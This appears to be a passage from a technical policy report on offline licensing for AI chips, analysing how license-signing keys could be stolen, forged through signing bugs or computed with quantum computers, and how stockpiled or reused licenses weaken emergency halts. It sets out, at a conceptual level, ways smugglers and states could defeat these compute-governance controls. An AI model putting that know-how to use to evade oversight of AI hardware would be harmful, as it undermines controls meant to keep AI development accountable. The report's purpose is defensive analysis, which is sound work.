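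Electricity use might help with detection. At 700 watts each, 10,000 H100s draw about seven megawatts before cooling. Ansari considers power monitoring good enough for coarse detection, but it can't by itself distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study gives the method's false-alarm rate.

Inspectors who reached the hidden site would also find little physical evidence of forgery. CNAS proposes chips that show permanent signs of tampering, but loading a forged license doesn't involve physical tampering. The inspectors would have to compare the license files or the chip's own records with the issuer's records.

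An issuer that is sure someone is forging licenses may still be unable to stop the chips the forger already has. A smuggler won't install firmware with a new verification key, and finished security blocks can't accept a new key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that flawed security features could require replacing millions of expensive chips. Honest owners would bear most of that disruption, since smugglers wouldn't hand in their chips.

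### Smuggling, theft and an emergency halt

How much forgery damages export enforcement depends on whether the government relaxed its export controls when it introduced licensing. If it kept the controls, forgery brings back today's situation, in which a smuggled chip works but the smuggler still has to get it across the border. If it relaxed them because it trusted the licenses, the chips may already be in countries that couldn't previously buy them, and forgery leaves the government worse off than it was before licensing. O'Gara and colleagues expect that governments would need extremely high confidence in such mechanisms before rolling back controls, and would probably still want several layers of defense.

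For theft, it matters more who can forge licenses. In a December article, CNAS (2024) cites Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module that helps deter theft by allowing only legitimate firmware and operating systems on a device. Usage licenses could deter the theft of AI chips if thieves expect stolen chips not to work. An intelligence agency that secretly obtained the license-signing key would probably not share it with ordinary thieves, since wider use would make discovery more likely. If the key leaked publicly, or a forger began to sell licenses, stolen chips would be worth almost as much as legitimate ones.

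An emergency halt is more sensitive to a small number of forgers. If the owners of 10,000 chips out of a million have forged licenses, a halt still stops 99% of the chips. But the owners who carry on would be those most willing to ignore the danger. On the figures above, they could do 10^25 operations in about a month while everyone else fell behind.

A halt makes forgers easier to find, because a data center that keeps drawing full power stands out more when most AI chips are idle. But inspectors would have to act within weeks and might need access to another country's facilities.

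Suspicion could cause trouble even if nobody had forged anything. O'Gara and colleagues warn that developers who suspect their rivals of breaking the rules may race ahead to avoid falling behind. If a rumor spread that an issuer's key had leaked, the issuer would struggle to reassure them, because it can't prove that no copy exists.

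## How the power to sign licenses can be stolen or computed

An outsider can gain the power to sign licenses by stealing or misusing the issuer's key, by exploiting a mistake in making or checking signatures, or by computing the private key from the verification key in the chip. The usual defenses against theft do little to stop someone from computing the key, so an issuer that guards its key well can still lose control of the chips.

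### Theft and misuse of the key

A license-signing key for a 256-bit elliptic curve is a 32-byte number. A thief can copy it without removing the original, so the issuer may not notice. Petrie recommends keeping the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages internally and never releases the key. An intruder then has to break the device's protections or get it to sign something it shouldn't.

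Getting the module to sign a license is probably easier than stealing its key. The module signs whatever an authorized computer sends, so an intruder who controls that computer, or an employee who takes a bribe, can obtain licenses for any chip without seeing the key. This does less damage than stealing the key, because new signatures stop when the attacker loses access. The module can also keep a log, which the issuer can compare with the licenses it meant to approve.

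The volume of signatures limits how closely people can supervise the signing. In the firmware design, a million chips with 6.8-day licenses need about 147,000 signatures a day. Officials could check the day's list and carry it to a module with no network connection. The same number of chips with security blocks would need about 23,000 signatures a second, each for a nonce that a chip has just produced. The module would need a near-permanent link to a computer that accepts outside requests, and nobody could review the licenses one by one.

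A random nonce also doesn't identify the chip that produced it, so an approved owner could submit nonces from a smuggler's chips along with their own. The issuer could limit how many licenses each owner gets, but an owner with idle chips could still give the smuggler the licenses those chips don't need.

The issuer can lose its key as well as leak it. If someone destroyed every copy, nobody could license the chips again. Petrie therefore recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places, although each one gives a thief another target.

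### Requiring several signatures

Requiring several parties to approve each license, known as a quorum, helps with both stolen and lost keys. Petrie suggests that chips could require signatures from a fraction of the approved regulators, such as two thirds. With three regulators, any two could issue a license, so a thief with one key couldn't license anything, and losing one key wouldn't stop the chips.

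Suppose each regulator has a 5% chance of losing its key to a thief during the chips' working lives. If the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get at least two of the three keys is about 0.7%. But the regulators might buy the same security module or use the same signing software. An attack on one would then probably work on the others, and the risk would rise toward 5%.

With a two-of-three quorum, two allied regulators could also license chips over the objections of the third, which matters if the third represents a rival state.

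Regulators can build a quorum in two ways. The chip can store three verification keys and check two signatures, or the regulators can use threshold signing, in which each holds a share of a single private key and they produce one ordinary signature together. Threshold signing suits small security blocks because the chip stores one key and checks one signature. Both methods protect about equally well against theft, but threshold signing is weaker against a quantum computer.

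Neither version protects the firmware-signing key, which a thief could use to bypass the license check in the firmware design. Petrie points out that an attacker could steal the key or get an employee of the chip maker to add a backdoor. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose that chips in a related system of on-chip rules accept an update only if enough stakeholders named in advance have authorized it. A similar rule for licensing firmware would stop one company from removing the check by itself, though it might also delay urgent security fixes.

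### Mistakes in making signatures

Sony's PlayStation 3 ran only software that Sony had signed with ECDSA, the algorithm Petrie proposes for security blocks. ECDSA requires a fresh secret number k for every signature, but Sony used the same k repeatedly. Two signatures with the same k give two equations with two unknowns, k and the private key, so anyone who has both signatures can solve for the key. A group called fail0verflow presented the mistake at a hacker conference in Berlin in December 2010. The group had exploited Sony's error, not a weakness in elliptic curves. With the private key, people could sign their own software and consoles would accept it as Sony's.

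A license issuer would give attackers many more signatures to study. A data center with 10,000 chips and a thousand blocks per chip would receive 20 million signatures a day. Even a slight bias in k can reveal the private key to someone with enough signatures. The standard remedy is to calculate k from the private key and the message, so that the issuer doesn't depend on a random number generator. But the signing software can still contain errors, and if all members of a quorum use the same software, one error could expose all their keys.

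In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, espionage malware that could spread by posing as a Windows update from Microsoft. The attackers had exploited Microsoft's Terminal Server licensing service, which gave business customers certificates for managing their software licenses. Microsoft had mistakenly made these certificates valid for signing software too, and the service still used MD5, a hash function for which researchers had published a collision (two inputs with the same hash) in 2004. The attackers forged a certificate with the same hash as a genuine one, so they could copy Microsoft's signature onto it and Windows would trust it. Microsoft withdrew its trust in the certificates in June 2012.

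The Flame case is a good reason to use the license-signing key only for licenses and to build chips that reject its signature on anything else. It also supports Petrie's assumption that governments may know of unpublished cryptographic weaknesses, because the cryptographer Marc Stevens found that Flame's creators had used a collision method that nobody had published.

### Mistakes in checking signatures

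A mistake in the chip's signature check can be worse than a stolen key, because it may let forged licenses pass on every batch. In 2022 the security researcher Neil Madden reported that recent versions of Java accepted an ECDSA signature made of two zeros for any message. The programmers had left out a test that both numbers were in the permitted range. Oracle fixed Java with an update, but nobody can update a check built into a chip's circuitry.

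Thousands of security blocks don't protect against such a mistake if they all contain it. Petrie therefore suggests putting several different block designs on each chip, so that one flaw doesn't unlock all of them.

Attackers can also bypass a correctly implemented signature check. Petrie and Aarne describe how a precisely timed disturbance in the supply voltage can make an unprotected chip accept unsigned firmware. As with other physical attacks, the attacker has to repeat this on every chip.

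The security engineer Rohlf (2024) compares on-chip licensing to digital rights management, the technology that restricts copying of films and games. In both cases, the person with the most reason to break the lock possesses it, can study it indefinitely, and may refuse updates. Rohlf also argues that the cost of an attack should grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. Any software flaw shared by every chip would violate this requirement.

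The comparison fits less well for designs that use public-key signatures. A film player has to contain a key that decrypts the film, which a patient owner may be able to extract, whereas a chip that only checks signatures contains no key that could sign a license. But that doesn't help if the issuer makes Sony's mistake or if someone can compute the private key.

### Computing a key on ordinary computers

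In 2009 Benjamin Moody, a calculator enthusiast, computed the private key that Texas Instruments used to sign the operating system of its TI-83 Plus calculator. The key was only 512 bits long, and it was for RSA, a signature scheme that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The calculation took about 73 days on one home computer. Other enthusiasts then pooled their computers to find the signing keys for more of the company's calculators. Texas Instruments sent legal demands to websites that published the keys, but the keys stayed in circulation.

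The TI-83 Plus went on sale in 1999, the same year researchers first publicly factored a 512-bit RSA number. Its key was therefore weak from the start, and ten years later a hobbyist could break it.

Designers of security blocks might also use short keys to save space. The 9,000-gate circuit that Petrie cites works with a 163-bit curve. On ordinary computers, the best general attack takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of points on the curve, or roughly 3 × 10^24 for 163 bits. If we generously assume that an AI chip can do ten billion steps a second, 10,000 chips would need almost a thousand years, and a million chips almost ten. That is far beyond a smuggler's means, but close enough to be a concern with a state that can build specialized chips. Attacking a 256-bit curve would take about 10^14 times as long.

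### How Shor's algorithm finds an elliptic-curve key

A quantum computer could find the private key in far fewer steps, using an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. The attacker knows the fixed point G and the verification key Q, and wants the private key d for which Q = dG.

The attacker can calculate the point uG + vQ for any whole numbers u and v. Since Q = dG, this point equals (u + vd)G. If u decreases by d and v increases by one, u + vd stays the same, and so does the point. For example, if d is 4, the pairs (7, 1) and (3, 2) both give 11G. The points therefore repeat in a pattern that depends on d.

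An ordinary computer can look for two pairs that give the same point, using the square-root search described above. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can hold a combination of many values, called a superposition. Shor's algorithm starts with a superposition of all the pairs and calculates uG + vQ for the whole combination. It then applies a quantum Fourier transform, which makes results that fit the repeating pattern reinforce each other and the rest largely cancel out. Measuring the qubits before this step would produce a random pair and reveal nothing useful.

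A measurement then gives numbers from which an ordinary computer can calculate d. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts seven arithmetic operations for this calculation. One measurement is enough more than half the time, according to *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026). The attacker can check a candidate d by computing dG and comparing it with Q, and run the algorithm again if they don't match.

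Nearly all the work goes into calculating uG + vQ. Schrottenloher does this with 28 point additions for secp256k1, Bitcoin's 256-bit curve. Each addition takes between two and three million Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit only if two others are both 1.

RSA is also vulnerable to Shor's algorithm, but elliptic curves are an easier target because their keys are shorter. Andersen and Greplova (2026) note in *What do new quantum resource estimates mean for encryption* that a 256-bit elliptic-curve key is safer than a 2048-bit RSA key against ordinary computers but easier for a quantum computer to break. The short keys that keep Petrie's security blocks small also reduce the size of the quantum computer needed to break them.

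### How large a quantum computer it would take

Physical qubits make frequent errors, so engineers plan to combine many of them into each logical qubit, which is reliable enough for a long calculation. How many they need depends on the hardware. Three groups published estimates in 2026 for breaking a 256-bit key:

| Hardware | Physical qubits | Time | Some of the assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting circuits (Google) | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | One error per thousand operations; controls that react in 10 microseconds |
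| Neutral atoms (Oratomic) | 9,739 | About 2.5 years | About 0.7 errors per thousand operations; error-correction rounds of 1 millisecond |
| Neutral atoms (Oratomic) | 11,961 | 264 days | As above |
| Neutral atoms (Oratomic) | About 26,000 | 10 days | Rounds of 1 millisecond; many operations in parallel |
| Trapped ions (IonQ) | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt | Error-correction rounds of 29.5 milliseconds |

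The Google estimate comes from *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, by Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026). They describe two circuits for secp256k1, one with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and one with at most 1,450 and 70 million. They withheld the circuits for fear of misuse, but published a cryptographic proof that they had circuits of the stated size. Schrottenloher soon published circuits with about 1.5% more qubits and slightly fewer gates. Schrottenloher also gives a version for any 256-bit prime field, which would cover other curves that an issuer might choose. It needs no more qubits but roughly 46% more gates.

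The neutral-atom estimates come from Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) at the company Oratomic, in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*. The 2.5-year figure follows from their formula for the required resources, and they call the 26,000-qubit version preliminary. Their estimates use one-millisecond rounds, but rounds in a recent experiment took several milliseconds. Researchers have trapped about 6,100 atoms in one array without computing with them, and have run error-corrected operations on systems of up to about 500 qubits.

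IonQ's *We Just Published the First Full-Stack Blueprint for Breaking 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Signatures* (2026) gives each attempt at least a 40.7% chance of success, or 63.3% under common mathematical assumptions. An attacker would therefore need three to six attempts, or 77 to 154 days, for a 95% chance of getting the key. IonQ says a machine of the required size fits its plans for around 2028, but it sells quantum computers and has an interest in sounding confident.

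Nobody has announced a machine close to any of those in the table. IonQ said in September 2026 that no quantum computer capable of running its attack exists. Google's most advanced processor, Willow, has 105 physical qubits, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. Even the smallest machine in the table would need more than 90 times as many. But Babbush and colleagues expect progress to come in jumps as engineers overcome particular obstacles, so current qubit counts may be a poor guide to how soon such a machine will arrive.

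On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to new cryptography. It said unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed "a significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to CNA's *Why the race is on to protect encryption*. A separate statement, co-signed by the White House cyber office, said recent advances were not an immediate or widespread threat. Without details of the discoveries, outsiders can't tell how much they weaken elliptic curves, if at all. Live Trading News' *The Quantum Threat Is a Threat to Society, Not Just the Banks*, which promotes a security vendor, says the NSA flagged every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, which use longer keys.

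Longer keys would help much more against ordinary computers than against quantum ones. By Babbush and colleagues' rule of thumb, breaking a 384-bit curve would take about 1,700 logical qubits, and it would take perhaps three or four times as many gates as breaking a 256-bit curve. The square-root attack on an ordinary computer would take about 2^64 times as long.

### Why a slow machine would be enough

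Babbush and colleagues distinguish between attacks that must finish within minutes and "at-rest" attacks on keys that remain exposed for a long time. A thief has about ten minutes on average to redirect a Bitcoin payment in transit, but someone attacking a license-signing key has years, because the matching verification key may stay in the chips for as long as they work.

The attacker could start as soon as the first chip went on sale, or earlier if the issuer published the key. A chip could delay the attack by storing only a hash of the verification key and receiving the key itself with each license, but the first license would reveal the key. Some Bitcoin addresses similarly reveal only a hash of the public key until the owner spends the money.

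Nonces don't prevent this attack either, because the quantum computer has to find the private key only once, and the attacker can do this long before a chip produces a nonce. An ordinary computer can then sign every license, however short the deadline.

Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis suggesting that a generation of AI chips stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after launch. If an attacker started the 264-day calculation on launch day, the chips would have two to three useful years left when it finished. Only the smallest neutral-atom machine, which would take 2.5 years, would finish so late that the key might be of little use for frontier work.

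The machine would also have to be built while the chips are still useful for frontier work. According to CNA, some experts see a significant chance that one will appear between 2029 and 2031. By then, chips launched in 2026 will be near or past the end of their time at the frontier. Chips with security blocks would arrive later. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years, so work that began at the end of 2026 would produce chips between late 2027 and late 2030. Those chips would be useful for frontier work until some time between 2030 and 2034. An elliptic-curve key built into them would be exposed during the years when these experts think an attack could become possible.

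Whoever owns the first such machine may have more valuable targets than a license-signing key. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, expects early quantum computers to be scarce and expensive, and attackers to use them on long-lived keys that give lasting access. A license-signing key fits that description, but so do many others. On IonQ's figures, one machine could break about six to nine keys a year, so the license-signing key would have to rank near the top of the owner's targets.

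A state cut off from AI chips might find it worthwhile to compute the signing key with a quantum computer, since even an expensive attack costs little per chip if it unlocks hundreds of thousands of them. The computer's owner could also sell the key to smugglers who could never build such a machine.

### Quorums and batch keys against a quantum computer

A quorum protects against theft because a thief has to break into several organizations, but an attacker with a quantum computer can compute the private keys without breaking into any. If a chip stores three elliptic-curve verification keys and requires two signatures, the attacker can read all three keys from the chip and compute the private keys for any two. Babbush and colleagues observe that the computation needed to attack multi-signature Bitcoin transactions grows only in proportion to the number of signatures required, and that several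 machines can share the work.

On IonQ's figures, one private key takes an average of 41 to 63 days to compute, including failed attempts. Two would take 81 to 126 days. Even if the chip required signatures from six out of nine regulators, computing the six keys would take only 244 to 379 days on average, or about two months if the attacker had six machines. With threshold signing, the chip has a single verification key, so the attacker needs only one private key however many regulators share it.

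Separate keys for different batches of chips work better against a slow machine. If a million chips were divided evenly among 100 keys, one IonQ-style machine would need 11 to 17 years to break all of them, by which time the chips would be obsolete. An attacker could still start with the keys that cover most of their chips. A machine as fast as the one Babbush and colleagues describe could break all 100 keys in about 38 hours.

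The attacker may also save effort by breaking several keys together. Babbush and colleagues cite an earlier method that needs about 200 million Toffoli gates to break one key but about 50 million per key when it breaks several at once.

Even an issuer that could replace the keys in its chips would need to know when. Babbush and colleagues think governments and companies may become more secretive as they get closer to building a quantum computer that can compute signing keys, and that the first sign of one could be a theft of cryptocurrency.

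## Why licenses that work offline widen the exposure

A chip that accepts licenses made in advance can keep running for weeks after the issuer has stopped signing them. Its owner might be reusing an old license, working through a stock of unused ones, or loading forgeries. These look alike to an outsider, because in each case a chip that should have stopped is still computing. But they need different defenses, and a chip safe from one may have no protection against the others.

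### Reuse, stockpiling and forgery

To reuse a license, the owner has to undo the chip's record of having accepted it. Petrie warns that standard flash memory is a poor place for this record, because someone outside the chip can usually rewrite it. The owner could copy the memory before loading a license, run the chip until the allowance is gone, then restore the copy and load the same license again. Having the chip sign its record doesn't help, because the older copy has a valid signature too, so the chip needs memory that can change in only one direction.

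Stockpiling is simpler. An owner who has saved licenses 14 to 30 has genuine, unused licenses for the right chip, in the right order. Even a perfect record of used licenses would not cause the chip to reject them.

A fresh nonce defends against both, because each license works only for the chip's current nonce. But it doesn't stop forgery, because it shows only that the license was made recently, not that the issuer made it. A forger can read the nonce from the chip, as an honest owner would, and sign it.

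| Defense | Reuse | Stockpiling | Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent record of used license IDs | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Expiration date and a trustworthy clock | Ends it on that date | Ends it on that date | No effect; the forger chooses the date |
| Fresh nonce | Stops it | Stops it if the chip also limits its saved allowance | No effect |

The condition on stockpiling matters for security blocks. In Petrie's 2025 design, each valid license adds to the block's allowance, and the listed rules include no maximum. An owner could load a license, request another for the new nonce, and repeat. If the issuer approves requests automatically and each round trip takes a second, the owner could add 3,600 half-day allowances in an hour, enough for almost five years. A watchful issuer would notice, since a chip with a thousand blocks would send 3.6 million requests in that hour instead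 of its usual 2,000 a day. A safer design would have the block refuse new licenses while it still has more than a few days' allowance.

With that limit in place, a nonce also reduces the damage from a forger who can use the issuer's signing machine only briefly. If the chips accept offline license tokens, an intruder can sign years of them in one visit. A smuggler needs a million 18-day licenses to run 10,000 chips for five years, and a machine that signs a thousand a second would produce them in 17 minutes. If the chips use nonces, the intruder can sign only for nonces the chips have already produced, so the chips stop working within days of the intruder losing access. Nonces don't limit someone who has stolen or computed the key itself, because that person can sign at any time.

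### Scarce memory and long licenses

In the firmware design, a chip with 100 spare eFuses needs licenses of about 18 days to cover five years. A cleverer way of encoding the record wouldn't help, because the chip can't record anything new without setting at least one more fuse. Licenses of other lengths would need more fuses or fewer:

| License length | Fuses needed for five years |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,826 |
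| 6.8 days (10^15 cycles at 1.7 gigahertz) | 269 |
| 18.3 days | 100 |
| 6 months | 10 |

Restarts make this worse, because a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current license. Suppose a chip restarts once a month and loses half a license each time, on average. Sixty restarts would waste 30 licenses' worth of use, and each of the other 70 would have to last 26 days to cover five years.

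O'Gara and colleagues suggest burning fuses in sequence only for values that rise slowly, such as the number of licenses used. For counts that rise faster, they describe a chip that keeps the count in ordinary memory and uses a capacitor to power copying it to flash memory when the power fails. The flash would need protection against tampering, perhaps in a secure enclosure.

The fuse shortage mainly affects chips already on the market. A designer could add 2,000 fuses to a new chip, but a firmware update can't add fuses to an existing one. Offline licensing delivered by firmware update, the version that might be ready soonest, is therefore also the most likely to need long licenses.

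### How long chips run after the issuer stops

If each license lasts T days and a chip has S spare licenses when the issuer stops, the chip can run for at least S × T days. It can also use whatever remains of its current license, which is anywhere from nothing to T days. If renewal dates are spread evenly across many chips, the average is (S + ½) × T days, and the last chip stops after (S + 1) × T. The table gives the average in days, with the last chip in brackets:

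| License length | No spares | 1 spare | 4 spares | 12 spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 (1) | 1.5 (2) | 4.5 (5) | 12.5 (13) |
| 6.8 days | 3.4 (6.8) | 10 (14) | 31 (34) | 85 (88) |
| 18.3 days | 9 (18) | 27 (37) | 82 (91) | 228 (237) |

These figures assume the chips run at full speed. Slower chips would last longer but do about the same total work.

A developer with 100,000 H100s, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, could still do substantial work after the halt. With 6.8-day licenses and no spares, the chips would do about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold for high-impact models. With 18-day licenses and four spares, they would do 2.8 × 10^26. An American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

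Owners who expect a halt will probably have as many spare licenses as the issuer allows. They can also build up a surplus quietly by requesting enough licenses for full-speed use but running the chips at 90% of their normal clock speed, which saves about 36 days' worth of licenses in a year.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* presents offline licensing as a controllable pause button that would still work on isolated machines. The pause could take months to take effect if owners have large stocks of licenses. Petrie wants issuers to choose the number of licenses per chip so that renewals aren't a burden but regulators can still stop the chips in an emergency. These aims conflict, because if an honest owner's chips can run for two weeks without contact with the issuer, they can also run for two weeks after a halt.

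Challenge-response licenses have the same problem, although the reserve is in the chip rather than in a file. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days in case the network fails, but Petrie's calculations are based on two renewals a day. Each security block could hold several days' allowance and top it up every 12 hours, but chips would then keep running for several days after the issuer stopped renewing their licenses. Unlike a stock of tokens, a security block's reserve is lost in a power cut, which helps the issuer.

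### What the issuer doesn't hear, and what the chip doesn't

Forged licenses never pass through the issuer's server, but offline tokens make it normal for honest owners to go without contacting the issuer too. If a working data center has to renew its licenses every day, the issuer can ask questions as soon as the requests stop. An owner with 18-day licenses and four spares could go three months without making a request and not seem unusual.

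Requiring the chip to report is one way to get more information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an option, which it also calls offline licensing, where chips periodically share certificates about their work and lose some functions if no confirmation of receipt arrives in time. If a separate key signed the confirmations, someone who had stolen only the license-signing key couldn't keep the chip fully working. But the owner would need regular contact with the outside world, and the main attraction of tokens is that they avoid this.

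Offline chips may also miss news of a key change. *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2025), a draft for an internet research group, describes a similar problem with the root key of DNSSEC, which authenticates internet address lookups. The key is due to change about every three years, and its managers plan to announce each new one several years in advance so that manufacturers can build it into their products. But a device that has been off for many years might have only an old key, and might then be unable to verify the address of its update server.

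An isolated data center could miss an announcement by accident in the same way, and a smuggler would ignore it on purpose. Nothing in an offline chip would reveal that its verification key was out of date.

### The case for tokens

The strongest argument for tokens is that the issuer can keep the license-signing key disconnected and use it rarely. Five 18-day licenses would cover a chip for about three months. For a million chips, that is five million signatures, which a machine signing a thousand a second would finish in under an hour and a half. The issuer could bring the key out of a vault four times a year, with officials watching. With so few signing sessions, the people who each hold part of the secret key, whom Richardson calls "key executives", could attend in person.

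The issuer could sign a quarter's supply of licenses in advance, store them on a server, and send each chip one license at a time. In an emergency it would stop releasing them, and owners would have only those they had already received. Someone who broke into the server could steal up to three months of licenses but not the signing key. Each stolen license would work on only one chip, so the theft wouldn't help a smuggler whose chips weren't on the approved list.

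This isn't possible with nonces, which need signing machines that are always online. Those machines are exposed to both intruders and sabotage. If chips had a 12-hour allowance and no reserve, an attacker who disabled the machines for 12 hours would stop every chip.

Isolated data centers have another reason to prefer tokens, since renewing them doesn't require any data to leave the site. An owner can list the chips' device IDs once and then bring in licenses on a physical drive, a method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes. At about 100 bytes per license, a delivery for 10,000 chips would be one megabyte. If the chips instead had to issue a nonce for each license, and each chip had a thousand security blocks, every renewal would send out 160 megabytes of random-looking data, or 320 megabytes a day. Someone could use that data to smuggle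 out a 100-gigabyte model in about ten months, or a list of passwords in the first renewal.

The better choice therefore depends on whether the issuer cares more about protecting its key or about halting chips quickly. An export regulator that wants to make smuggled chips useless within a month or two could accept tokens and keep its key in a vault. An issuer that must be able to halt chips within a day in an emergency would need either a constant connection or very small stocks of tokens.

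### Replacing a broken verification key

If someone else can sign with the license-signing key, the issuer needs a new key pair, and chips have to stop accepting the old verification key. In the firmware design, the chip maker would sign a firmware update containing the new verification key. The owner would install the update and raise the minimum firmware version in the chip's permanent memory. Without the higher minimum, anyone with the chip could reinstall the old firmware, which still accepts the old key.

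Petrie would ask owners to raise the version floor when they first install the licensing firmware, and use device attestation to check that they had. The same procedure would work for a key change. As an incentive, the paper suggests making compliance a condition of the warranty or of an owner's favorable status for future export approvals.

The update would cause some disruption for honest owners, because updated chips would reject stored licenses signed with the old key. A chip that received the update before its new licenses would stop working. Isolated sites would need both delivered, and the issuer would have to replace more licenses at sites with larger stocks.

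Keys in the chip's physical circuitry are much harder to replace. Richardson notes that manufacturers often burn the key for a device's first startup program into fuses, and can't change it without replacing the device. If a maker loses control of the key that authorizes updates, it may have to recall every device and service it with special equipment. In a case Richardson cites, extortionists in 2023 published private keys that the computer maker MSI used for its firmware. The matching public keys for some of these were fixed in the hardware of computers MSI had already sold. A security block with its verification key in mask ROM would have the same problem.

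A chip designer could include spare verification keys. Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys*, a chip maker's technical guide, describes a permanent store of several public keys and a table that marks which are no longer valid. A licensing chip could have four such keys, and the issuer could keep the matching private keys in four separate places. If a thief stole one, the issuer would instruct chips to reject signatures made with it and switch to another key. But no keys could be added after manufacture, and a weakness in the signature scheme would affect all four.

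An issuer with online signing machines could also use two levels of keys. It would keep a master key in a vault and use it to authorize a working key for the machines, and chips would check both signatures. If someone stole the working key, the issuer would authorize a replacement with a higher version number. Chips that had received the higher number would reject the stolen key.

Spare keys and working keys both depend on a message reaching the chip, and the chip's owner controls which messages reach it. A forger can choose not to load the new firmware, the revocation or the license with a higher version number, and the old chip will continue to accept the forged licenses.

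CNAS proposes a security module that would block a chip unless its firmware is up to date, which would force users to install security fixes. But an offline chip needs some way to tell that its firmware is out of date. The issuer could refuse new licenses to anyone who hadn't updated, which would work well on owners who need genuine licenses, but not on someone who can forge them.

A limit in the firmware could give the chip maker a separate way to restrict forgers. For example, the firmware might accept license IDs only up to 60, with at most 18 days per license. A forger whose chip had reached license 40 could run it for about another year, but would then need newer firmware from the maker, which would contain the new verification key. The drawback is that honest owners would also need regular updates, and would lose the use of their chips if the updates stopped.

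Even without such a limit, replacing the key is worthwhile. It protects honest owners' chips if someone steals them later, because the thief can't return to the old firmware, though it doesn't recover chips that a forger already has. Owners with large stocks of tokens may get this protection later because they can delay the update. If the issuer enforces the update by withholding licenses, a site with 18-day licenses and four spares can delay it for 91 days. A site that depends on daily challenge-response licenses would have to update within about a day.

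### Limiting the stock

The most direct way to limit stockpiling is to require, as Petrie suggests, attestation that the owner has used earlier licenses. If the issuer has sent licenses numbered up to 20 and the chip reports 17 as the highest it has used, the owner has at most three spares, plus whatever remains of license 17. The issuer can use this method to keep stocks as small as it wants, but isolated sites would have to send reports out.

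The report can be trusted only if the key that signs it is secure. An owner who extracted a chip's device key could falsely report stored licenses as used, but would have to extract the key from each chip to do so across all of them. A license forger can ignore the reporting requirement.

An expiration date would limit the stock of saved licenses without any reports. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists one as a possible part of a license, and O'Gara and colleagues explain that the chip would need a real-time clock, which measures the date rather than the chip's own activity. However many licenses an owner had saved, none would work after the last expiration date. The clock would need a battery to keep running when the chip was off, and it would have to resist attempts to slow it down by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply. If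 an owner could make it run at half speed, a 30-day license would last 60 days. O'Gara and colleagues treat such secure clocks as a subject for research.

Shorter licenses would leave a chip with less remaining use after a halt. The issuer could still keep its key offline, because daily licenses for a million chips over a quarter would require about 91 million signatures, which would take roughly 25 hours at a thousand a second. The chip's scarce permanent memory is a greater obstacle to shorter licenses. Owners would also have less time to recover from a missed delivery.

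A softer penalty for lacking a valid license might make short licenses more acceptable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes adding a secure processor to enforce rules on a chip, suggests allowing a basic set of safe actions without a valid license and requiring licenses only for particular activities, such as very large training runs. An honest owner could then do some useful work during an outage, and the issuer could allow smaller reserves. But the processor would have to distinguish safe work from dangerous work, which is much harder than counting clock cycles. Shorter licenses would also do little to hinder a forger, who would need only 10,000 signatures a day to keep 10,000 chips running on daily licenses.

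Inspections are more useful against forgery. Inspectors should compare the highest license ID each chip has used with the issuer's records, which would reveal spare licenses as well as careless forgeries. Searching for hidden license files would be pointless, since a memory stick could hold millions of them.

Inspectors don't need to check every chip. If 1% of a site's 10,000 chips are missing or show the wrong number, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The inspectors must choose the sample themselves and arrive without warning, as Petrie recommends, or the owner could prepare the chips in advance. They can also only visit sites they know about.

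## License signatures meant to withstand quantum computers

A post-quantum signature does the same job as an elliptic-curve one, but forging it requires solving a different mathematical problem, one that Shor's algorithm doesn't help with. Petrie wants at least some of the security blocks on each chip to use such signatures, but doesn't choose a scheme.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two suitable standards in August 2024. According to FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks*, ML-DSA is the primary standard and SLH-DSA is a backup based on different mathematics. NIST had approved two older schemes, LMS and XMSS, in 2020.

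### Lattice signatures: ML-DSA

ML-DSA protects its private key with small errors. If someone picks two secret numbers, x and y, and publishes the values of 5x + 7y and 3x + 2y, anyone can solve for both. If each published value is slightly off, solving the equations no longer gives the exact secrets. With hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows an efficient way to find them, even with a quantum computer. Cryptographers can restate the problem as finding a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions.

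The private key is two lists of small numbers, s and e. The public key is a table of numbers, A, and t = As + e. To sign a license, the issuer picks a fresh random y, rounds Ay, and hashes the rounded value together with the license to get c. It then computes z = y + cs. If z would reveal something about s, the issuer starts again with a new y. The signature is essentially c and z.

The chip computes Az − ct, which equals Ay − ce. Because ce is small, this rounds to the same value as Ay, so the chip can repeat the hash and compare the result with c. It also checks that z is small, because a forger could use ordinary algebra to find a large z that passes the hash comparison. The standard shortens the public key by dropping the last digits of t, and adds a short hint to each signature to correct the rounding errors this causes.

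ML-DSA groups its numbers into polynomials with 256 coefficients each, which makes the lattice "structured". The structure keeps the keys fairly small and the arithmetic fast. According to Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025), lattice schemes are often at least as fast as elliptic curves but require sending much more data.

### Hash-based signatures: LMS, XMSS and SLH-DSA

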